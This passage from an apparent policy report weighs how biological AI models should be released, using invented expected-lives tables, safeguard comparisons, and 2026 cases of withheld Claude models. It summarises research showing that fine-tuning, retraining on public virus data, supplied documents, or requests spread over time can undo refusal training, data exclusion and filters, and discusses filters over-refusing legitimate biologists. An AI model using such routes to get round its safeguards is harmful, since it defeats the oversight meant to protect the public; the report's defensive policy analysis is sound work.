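Neither policy tells a reviewer how to compare a faster vaccine with a small chance of a pandemic. The simplest way to do it is to put both in the same unit, expected lives, and repeat the sum for each way of releasing the model:

net benefit = expected lives saved − (added probability of a catastrophe × deaths in that catastrophe)

The estimates of benefit and harm should cover the same period, such as the five years before a better model arrives, and both should compare releasing the model with withholding it. The example below uses invented numbers for a model that helps design vaccines and assumes that a catastrophe would kill 1,000,000 people.

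| Option | Expected lives saved | Added probability | Net benefit | Added probability if ten times lower | Net benefit if ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 5,000 | 1% | −5,000 | 0.1% | +4,000 |
| Verified users only | 4,000 | 0.05% | +3,500 | 0.005% | +3,950 |
| Withheld | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of risks, open release is the worst option because it saves 5,000 people but causes 10,000 expected deaths. Restricting the model to verified users saves 1,000 fewer people but removes most of the danger. If both risks are ten times lower, open release is slightly better, with an expected net 4,000 lives saved compared with 3,950 under restricted access.

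Open release saves 1,000 more people than verified access. If a catastrophe would kill a million, that benefit justifies at most 0.1 percentage points of extra risk. Openness adds 0.95 points in the first case, far above the limit, and 0.095 points in the second, just below it. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore has to know whether doing so adds more or less than 0.1 points to the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

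The case for verified access is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Withholding the model would become the better choice only if verified access added a risk of more than 0.4%, eight times the first assumption. If the low risk estimates are correct, verified access saves 50 fewer expected lives than publishing the weights, but if the high estimates are correct, its expected outcome is better by 8,500 lives. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would expect a net loss of 500 lives from open release and a net gain of 3,725 from verified access.

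These results depend on the invented numbers. The advantage would shrink or disappear if verification kept out most of the useful researchers or did little to stop attackers.

### Where the added probability would come from

A tenfold disagreement about the risk is ordinary. The added probability of a successful attack is roughly the number of groups that would attempt one multiplied by how much the model raises each group's chance of success. If the model raised each group's chance by 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 1 percentage point if ten groups tried over five years, but only 0.1 if one did. Two experts who agree completely about what the model can do could therefore reach different columns of the table because they disagree about how many groups would try to start a pandemic.

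Experiments can inform only the second half of that estimate, and so far they conflict. The two studies of novices gave very different results for computer and laboratory work. Chan and colleagues review an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. They also cite a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. The OpenAI and RAND studies used models that are now old. A later analysis argues that even the laboratory trial understates the danger because hands-on experience matters less than people think.

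Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because each study measured a different stage of the work. They also expect the effect to depend on the user. A lone attacker might gain knowledge but still fail in the laboratory, while an organised group could divide the work among its members. State programmes would gain least in relative terms, but a small improvement might matter more for them. A trial with 153 novices can show whether a model helps novices a lot, but it can't distinguish an added risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, and it provides little evidence about groups that researchers couldn't recruit.

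### How much do the models help public health?

The evidence that AI helps with vaccines and treatments is good, but it mostly comes from the early stages of research. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used protein language models during the Covid-19 pandemic to predict how variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In a later project, researchers used a model called ProteinDPO to design more stable versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu and confirmed the results in the laboratory. Vaccine designers want stable proteins because the immune system responds best to proteins that keep their shape. According to Rivera, databases now hold about a million protein structures predicted by computer, compared with about 230,000 that scientists determined by experiment over 40 years.

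The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, is paying for some of this work. *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* (Cherian and Hebbeler) describes projects that use AI to find targets for vaccines against the Nipah and Lassa viruses, and to design the part of a vaccine that provokes an immune response. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat appearing.

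AI-designed viruses may also be useful as treatments. Researchers used the Evo models to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked when built. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that doctors might one day use phages against antibiotic-resistant infections. The experiment is also evidence of the risk of misuse, since it shows that a model can help design a complete, working virus.

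These are all research achievements, and none comes with a count of deaths prevented. A developer could still attempt an estimate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a pandemic in the next five years, a 50% chance that the model would bring the vaccine forward by ten days, and 10,000 lives saved by each of those days. Multiplying these gives 5,000 expected lives saved, the figure in the table. But most of the inputs are guesses, and the estimate falls to 500 if the vaccine arrives one day earlier rather than ten. The numbers behind the case for openness are therefore about as uncertain as those behind the case for caution, though advocates of release seldom mention this.

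### What restrictions cost legitimate researchers

The number of paused projects is one simple measure of the harm done by restricting laboratory work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that in 2025 the US government paused 40 projects that might have involved dangerous gain-of-function research, about half of them on tuberculosis, and that the projects remain on hold under the new policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of pandemic the ban is meant to prevent. Some of the other paused work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. A broadly defined rule can easily stop research like this while agencies work out what the rule means. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* (2025) warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats.

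Rivera argues that running an AI model through an API with controls on who can use it would be too expensive for the academic groups that build most biological tools. A rule that allows only verified access might therefore force them to withhold the model, unless somebody else pays for the servers. Rivera suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories could host high-risk models. API access also makes it harder for other scientists to improve a tool or build on it, which is one reason the table shows fewer lives saved with verified access than with open release.

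Wrongly refused requests are harder to count. The interviews in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's horizon scan can't show how often safeguards block well-intentioned work, and the refusals that Cai and colleagues recorded may have been correct.

Even an accurate filter can refuse many legitimate requests, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that biologists send a model a million requests about viruses and attackers send ten. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. That might be acceptable if each refusal only meant that a scientist spent ten minutes rephrasing a question, but not if the refusals all fell on the few laboratories working on a vaccine for the virus in question. Developers could find out which is happening by asking biologists to judge a random sample of refused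 requests and publishing the share that they considered legitimate. Estimates of the lives a restricted model would save should then be lowered to account for these refusals.

### What the sum leaves out

The table assumes that every catastrophe kills exactly a million people. Real losses from pandemics are "fat-tailed", meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. If a successful attack had a 90% chance of killing 100,000 people, a 9% chance of killing a million and a 1% chance of killing 100 million, the average would be 1.18 million deaths. About 85% of that average would come from the 1% case, for which there is the least evidence. Even this small increase over the table's figure would reverse the close result in the last column, with open release at 3,820 and verified access at 3,941. If the worst case were 500 million deaths instead, open release would do more harm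 than good even at the lower risks.

A developer can start with verified users and publish the weights later, but it can't recall the weights once they are published. If the risk turns out to be low, the wider public will have lost the benefits of using the model in the meantime. The case for starting with verified users is therefore stronger when better evidence is likely to arrive soon. It is weaker during an outbreak, because patients may die while the developer waits for better tests, and those losses are irreversible too.

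Some of the benefits might have come from other tools anyway. If free models could already provide 80% of the help, open release would save only 1,000 additional people and verified access 800. The advantage of openness would fall from 1,000 lives to 200, so openness would justify only a fifth as much extra risk. The developer has to adjust the danger in the same way, because attackers can use the free models too. A common mistake is to dismiss a model's risk because other models are available, while still crediting it with every vaccine it might contribute to.

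A model that helps to make vaccines also protects people against engineered pandemics, including those engineered with other tools. This protection could reduce the deaths in the second half of the sum, which are held fixed in the table. The benefit is real but easy to count twice, because the expected lives saved may already include it. A limited number of vaccine developers and public health laboratories probably do most of the defensive work, so verified access would preserve much of it as long as they are among the verified users.

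That condition matters because the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones who bear its risk. The sum counts every life equally, but a company earns money from a model in some countries, while a pandemic would reach all of them. According to Gavi's article, some countries have established systems for detecting outbreaks and assessing new vaccines, while others are still building theirs. Countries still building these systems would probably have more deaths from the same virus. They could also lose more from a restriction if the developer verifies well-known American and European institutions first and leaves out their scientists. Cherian and Hebbeler want researchers in Rwanda to have the same responsible access as those in Korea or the United States. A government could at least ask developers to report where their verified users are.

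### Three decision rules

An advantage of choosing the option with the highest expected value, as the table does, is that it counts the deaths that releasing a useful model would have prevented. The 2024 policy on pathogen research applied a qualitative version of this rule, based on whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks. GovAI's published estimate of deaths from lone attackers attempts a numerical version, but it covers only the harm. With either version, a developer who wants to release a model can choose assumptions that favor release. A reviewer could limit this by taking the probabilities from people with no stake in the release and by checking over what range of risks the recommended option remains the best.

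Under a fixed ceiling, a developer may not release a model if the remaining risk is above a set level, however useful the model might be. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted a rule of this type, and those that follow the EU's code in effect do too. The 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding is similar but stricter, because it rules out a whole class of work. Supporters of ceilings can argue that the people a pandemic would kill never agreed to the risk, and that promising cures shouldn't give a company permission to impose it. A ceiling also removes the need to estimate lives saved.

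A ceiling on risk doesn't remove the need to estimate the probability. Nuclear regulators can use numerical targets for severe accidents because engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, but there is no such record for AI-assisted pandemics. A ceiling can also forbid a good option. If the limit in the example were 0.01%, verified access would exceed it under the first set of risks, and the developer would have to forgo saving an expected 3,500 lives. Nor does a ceiling on each model limit the total risk. Twenty models that each add 0.05% would together add about 1%, as much as the open release in the table.

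The third rule is a presumption of openness, under which developers release a model unless someone can show that it is too dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues called for mandatory testing but still wanted federal officials to start from this presumption. Rivera reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended open models on the grounds of transparency, safety and equity, and that some studies predict they will add little risk in the near to medium term. But a GovAI report that Rivera cites argues that developers could achieve the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by releasing a model in stages.

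The presumption of openness works well for the great majority of biological models, which could do little harm, and it saves small laboratories from having to prove that their models are harmless. For those models, an expected-value calculation or a ceiling would give the same answer. The rules give different answers for the few models that have a listed priority capability. The evidence about those models will usually be inconclusive, so a presumption of openness would lead to their release, which nobody can undo. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 that a model with both important benefits and high-consequence harms would need its own decision-making process, covering how people may use it, what controls apply and what credentials users need.

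That process can combine a ceiling on risk with a comparison of benefits. The ceiling would exclude any option whose risk is intolerable at the cautious end of the range of estimates, and the comparison would choose among the rest. In the example, a ceiling of 0.1% would exclude open weights as long as experts couldn't rule out the first set of risks. Verified access would meet the ceiling and would be expected to save thousands more lives than withholding the model. The developer could reconsider publishing the weights once the high estimate had fallen below the ceiling.

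## When is changing the model enough?

A developer whose model is too risky to release can try to make it safer. The worked comparison of ways to release a vaccine-design model varied only the model's availability. If the developer could remove the dangerous capability and keep the useful ones, the risk of open release might fall below a government's ceiling, and nobody would have to check who the users were.

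Changing the model works only if the developer can separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones, which is difficult when vaccine researchers want the same predictions as an attacker. The change also has to last, and anyone who has the weights can try to reverse it.

### Ways to change a model or its service

Developers can first act before training, by leaving out sensitive data. For a language model, they use software to search the training documents for hazardous topics. For a biological model, they might leave out whole groups of viruses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that it's hard to remove all the dangerous material without harming useful biological knowledge, and that a model can sometimes infer dangerous facts from harmless ones.

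A developer that has already trained its model can try "unlearning", altering the model to remove particular knowledge. This is cheaper than retraining from scratch, but the knowledge can often be restored with modest effort. Some methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it. Chan and colleagues describe analyses that still detected hazardous information inside models whose answers suggested it was gone.

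Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and leaves its underlying capabilities in place. Cleverly worded prompts can get past it, and fine-tuning can remove it. It also suits biological models poorly. A chatbot can recognise that someone is asking for help with a weapon, but a protein or genome model typically receives only a sequence, which doesn't reveal the user's intent. Epoch AI found that most of the few biology-specific models with safeguards had been trained to avoid hazardous output, which seems to contradict this, but some of those are probably language models adapted for biology, which can refuse requests as a chatbot can.

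If the developer hosts the model, separate software can check each request and answer. All the companies in the Frontier Model Forum include this kind of automated monitoring in their safety frameworks. The forum described such filters for biological tools as only theoretical, but at least one already existed. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about a model of viral proteins, the AlphaFold 3 web server doesn't allow predictions for certain viral proteins.

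A service can also pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. A biologist with an innocent question then still gets some answer, so false alarms do less harm. But an attacker gets an answer too, so the developer has to test what the weaker model can do. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on ABLE show that a company's second-best model can still be highly capable.

| Measure | General-purpose models | Biological models | Once the weights are public |
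|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sensitive data | Limits factual knowledge, but the model can still use documents that a user supplies | Weakens performance on the excluded organisms | Lasts longer than the other measures, but further training can restore some capability |
| Unlearning | Experimental | Experimental | Modest effort can often reverse it |
| Refusal training | Standard | Poor fit for models that only process sequences | Fine-tuning can remove it |
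| Filtering requests and answers | Standard for hosted models | Rare | No effect |
| Passing requests to a weaker model | Possible for hosted models | Possible for hosted models | No effect |

### Biological models trained without viruses

Leaving out data is the only measure in the table that both suits biological models and has some effect after release. The developers of three well-known models tried it. EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from the training set of the published version of its protein model, ESM3. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The company's own comparison showed that this kind of filtering weakened ESM3 on viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere.

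A developer would hope for that result, but it came from testing the model as released. Chan and colleagues report that outside testers later got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts. This gave nobody a new design, because the proteins were already known, but it shows that a model can produce the kind of proteins its developer tried to exclude.

Evo's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, but within weeks outsiders had added human ones. Evo 2, a much larger successor, learned from 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers excluded the same viruses, this time with help from biosecurity experts, and measured the effect. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model predicted the DNA sequences of these viruses poorly.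 Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. When testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random.

Evo 2 was still useful elsewhere in medicine despite the exclusion. Researchers used it to build a classifier for mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, that outperformed earlier methods. Developers could separate the dangerous capability from this useful one because predicting the effects of human mutations doesn't require data on human viruses.

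Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Two groups showed in 2025 that it could. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained the model further on viruses that infect humans. It could then identify coronavirus variants that escape immunity slightly better than chance, although the new data included no sequences from that virus. It scored 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

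Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that excluded knowledge could return quickly in some cases, and that some relevant information may have been in the model all along. In a summary of their work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson caution that Evo 2's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured effects, far too low for reliable misuse. The group could test predictions of disease severity for only one type of virus, influenza A.

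Both results suggest that data exclusion isn't a permanent barrier, but neither shows that Evo 2 became dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that exclusion slows or deters people who want to misuse an open-weight model but doesn't block them. GovAI also expects language models to help people undo such safeguards. Exclusion would then offer less protection even if the biological model stayed the same, because more attackers would have the skill to retrain it.

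Some developers are trying to make model weights harder to retrain. Chan and colleagues describe "weight locking", a method several of them helped develop. It made ordinary fine-tuning of genome models less effective at restoring virus-related capabilities, but attackers who knew about the method recovered some of those capabilities. Chan and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

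### A longer-lasting result in language models

The best evidence that exclusion can last comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text without documents about dual-use biology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute collaborated on the work. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. A more selective version passed these documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

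The filtered models did no worse on subjects unrelated to the filtered material, but they knew much less about hazardous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods, which typically fail within a few hundred steps.

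O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, but not the filtering. A company that adapted a model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident.

However, the filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so filtering and circuit breaking worked better together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents. This vulnerability to supplied documents matters less where the documents are easy to find, because an attacker could read them without the model, and more where the model is an agent that can search the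 scientific literature and combine what it finds.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about hazardous biology, a measure that the Frontier Model Forum lists as experimental. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous topics. Even if the method had worked, a model trained on false information about viruses could mislead a vaccine researcher as easily as an attacker.

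A frontier model may not behave the same way. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were weaker than other open models of their size. The tests covered factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out work. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a few hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost.

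They think good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. The collection they used to attack their models was part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This probably helps explain why exclusion has looked weaker in biological models. Someone who wants to restore what Evo 2 lacks can use virus sequences from public databases, without paying experts to write anything. But the experiments measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable.

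### Biosecurity Data Levels

If an attacker's main obstacle is data, a government could protect modified models by controlling the data that would undo the changes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes doing this with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The paper shares several authors with the 2024 *Science* article on mandatory testing.

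Each level depends on what the data could teach an AI model.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with activity logs and limits on how much users can download |
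| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics infect new species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Pre-screening, in a secure research environment with the strictest monitoring |

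The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. Copies of existing virus sequences are already on computers around the world, and governments can't recall them, just as developers can't recall published weights. New data is easier to control because it starts in one laboratory and takes money and expertise to produce. Computing power and code are much more widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues think there would be less reason to worry about releasing models openly if researchers kept the most sensitive new data secure.

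Before collecting data, scientists would classify it with a simple tool, and a committee would review their decision by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and review the most concerning experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Unlike most US rules on pathogen research, these would also apply to private companies that receive no federal money.

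At the two highest levels, researchers would work in what the proposal calls a trusted research environment. They would run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. OpenSAFELY in England already gives researchers access to sensitive health records in this way. Researchers could train a model inside the environment, but couldn't export the weights if the training data was highly hazardous. They might therefore build a very useful vaccine model and be unable to share it with colleagues elsewhere.

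Bloomfield and colleagues identify several weaknesses in their plan. One is the assumption that measurements of what viruses do are much more valuable to a model than sequences alone. Several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences, and if models can learn enough this way, the levels would need revision. This is a serious problem because EVEscape learned from existing sequences, which the plan would not restrict.

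The plan would also be expensive. Secure environments need enough computing power to train AI models, which existing ones haven't had to provide on a large scale, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building them. Some of the proposed protections don't work reliably yet, including watermarks that would trace a leaked dataset to its source. The plan could also delay scientists. Committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and the plan's deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid this. Other countries with major biological research would have to adopt similar rules, because open data crosses borders easily.

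The definitions are still vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US policy on risky experiments for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define all four restricted levels. They expect the board to replace the phrase with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. These lists would help, but they would omit anything the board failed to foresee.

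Public health agencies might also object to restricting new virus sequences, even at BDL-1. The proposal would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But scientists often share sequences to find out whether an outbreak is under way, so an exemption that starts only after everyone agrees on that could come too late. Starting restrictions at BDL-3 would avoid most of this problem but leave more data available for retraining models.

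Even if the plan worked well, it wouldn't stop people from using today's public sequences to undo Evo 2's exclusion. But it might keep the restored model weak by denying attackers the better data they would need to improve it.

### What developers should have to show

In the invented example of a vaccine-design model, publishing the weights saved 5,000 expected lives but added a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. To meet a ceiling of 0.1%, a modification would have to remove at least nine-tenths of the added risk. The remaining 0.1% would still cause 1,000 expected deaths. Verified access to the unmodified model had a net benefit of 3,500 lives, so the modified model would have to save at least 4,500, or nine-tenths of the original benefit, to do as well.

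A government guideline should therefore ask a developer to test what the modified model can still do, starting with the test that first prompted concern. The developer should test the final version with the software tools and documents that users would have, because a model that has lost hazardous knowledge may still be able to apply it when a document supplies it. The test also needs questions that a model can't answer by guesswork. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, a common multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. Counting refusals isn't enough either, because in a study cited by Chan and colleagues, a language model's refusals were a poor guide to the risk of the proteins it designed.

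Developers should also describe what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several frontier companies had mentioned filtering hazardous data, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Evo 2's developers published its training data, so outsiders could examine what they had excluded. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model learned from a closed dataset. If publishing the data would be unsafe or would reveal trade secrets, a company could show it to a government tester in confidence.

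The modified model then has to withstand serious attempts to undo the change. Testers who didn't design the safeguard should make these attempts, with at least as much skill, money and data as a plausible attacker would have. For a hosted model, they would try to get past its refusals and filters. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model through its API, the testers should also try that route, because fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the weights stay secret. For an open-weight model, they need to retrain the model itself.

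The guideline should base its test on what the model can do after someone has reversed the change, and compare that with the trigger that prompted the modification. It should not require an irreversible change, because no known method would meet that requirement. On the published evidence, Evo 2 might well pass this test because the restored model performed poorly, but a stronger model with the same exclusion might fail.

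The developer of an open-weight model should have to leave a wide safety margin. Testers can show only that their own attacks failed, and later attackers will have better tools and perhaps better data. Unlike a company that hosts its model and can repair a broken filter, the developer can't fix the copies that other people have already downloaded.

The developer should next check whether the modified model has kept its useful capabilities, including those needed by the people most likely to lose them. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on subjects unrelated to the material they removed, which is reassuring for most users but not for a virologist, whose work is related to that material. A developer could ask vaccine researchers to name several tasks they rely on, then compare the original and modified models on each. For a hosted model, the comparison should include legitimate requests that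 the filters block. If the modified model does much worse, the developer should consider keeping the full version for verified users.

A developer that hosts its model should keep monitoring it after release. A filter that judges each message separately can miss someone who spreads a dangerous project over many harmless-looking requests, so the developer also needs to look for patterns over time. It should repeat the tests after significant updates and when outsiders report a new way around the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that detecting abuse accurately is difficult without invading users' privacy or flagging harmless research, which is a reason to have a person review an account before closing it. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model in this way, so its developer has to rely entirely on the tests before release.

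A hosted general-purpose model could meet all these conditions, because most of its users don't need detailed help with dangerous viruses and the company can correct its mistakes. Some biological models could meet them too, if their main uses have little to do with human viruses, such as studying human mutations.

Models built to study viruses are much harder to modify. The developers of Protein Set Transformer kept viruses in its training data because viruses are its subject. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the data infect humans. That argument is reasonable, but the experience with Evo 2 suggests that having few human viruses in the training data is weak evidence of safety once the weights are public. No modification seems likely to be enough for EVEscape, because the model would be useless without its forecasts of immune escape.

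## When should a model be withheld, and for how long?

A developer that can't make a model safe by changing it can still control when and in what form the model is released. It can choose not to train the model, keep the finished model inside the company, offer it through an API without publishing the weights, delay the release, or withdraw the model afterwards. All of these options become less useful once somebody else releases a comparable model, some faster than others.

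| Decision | What it achieves | What it still achieves once a comparable model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Not training the model | Nobody can use, steal or leak it, including the company's own staff | Very little, and defenders go without a tool |
| Training it but not releasing it | Outsiders can't use it unless they steal the weights | Little, unless this model would be cheaper or easier to misuse |
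| Offering it but keeping the weights | The developer can filter requests, close accounts and repair faults | A lot if the rival is also hosted and filtered, but little if the rival's weights are public |
| Delaying the release | Defenders get time to prepare | Time for the developer to improve its own safeguards |
| Withdrawing it after release | Every user loses access at once if the model is hosted, but copies of published weights keep working | Little, because users can switch to the rival |

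When a competitor offers a rival model only through its own servers, with working filters, a developer has a good reason to offer its own model on similar terms. The developer has no new reason to publish the weights, because downloadable weights would help an attacker much more than access to the filtered model does.

Not training the model is the only option that also rules out both theft and misuse by insiders. Its major drawback is that nobody finds out what the model could have done for vaccine research or defence. It makes most sense when the developer couldn't protect the finished weights, and NIST's draft advised against building a model in that case.

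### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The fullest real case of withholding a model comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it to the public. It did publish a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card without also selling the model.

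Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for the people who protect critical software. The 11 launch partners besides Anthropic included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Executive Order 14409 adopted a similar approach in June, with early release to trusted partners.

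Anthropic set no date for ending the restriction. Ending it seems to have depended on better safeguards, since Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic did not publish a test for when safeguards would be sufficient.

A company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so an outside check on the danger is valuable. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

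That result supports the restriction more than the head start, because attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), but that count doesn't show how many were serious or how many an older model would have missed. The seven months also give a rough limit on how long the restriction could have helped, because a rival that kept to the trend would have reached the same level around November.

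### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June, about two months after the restriction began. It built Fable 5 to make Mythos-level abilities more widely available while blocking or limiting the risky ones. The model had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic planned to lift some of the safeguards.

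By November both product lines had reached version 5.2. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, so it is now withholding some of the model's functions rather than the model itself. Most scientists seem to lose little, since Fable scored 74.6% on one benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. But the few virologists whose requests the filters block could lose a lot without much effect on the average.

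A Commerce Department directive of 12 June required a licence before Anthropic could export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare reports that the stated concern was a possible jailbreak, a way around the models' cyber safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

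The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The shutdown showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it also cut off Mythos 5 for the defenders Anthropic had chosen to receive it. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power or by what standard. Without a standard, Anthropic could not know in advance what evidence would get its models back online.

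### The November pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two further measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One concerns releasing models and the other training them, though news reports sometimes treated them as a single measure.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei has made lifting the pause conditional on improvements to the company's filters against misuse. Customers can still use the models already on sale, and vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

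Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the condition for extending it: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

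The training delay has the better exit condition because a decision is due in January, even though the standard for making it is vague. "Better filters" could mean a small improvement next week or a large one in two years.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since research continues in the meantime. The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They expect a larger effect from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up, they expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

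Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large share of one company's lead, but a small part of the time society needs to prepare.

### The cryptography findings, December 2026

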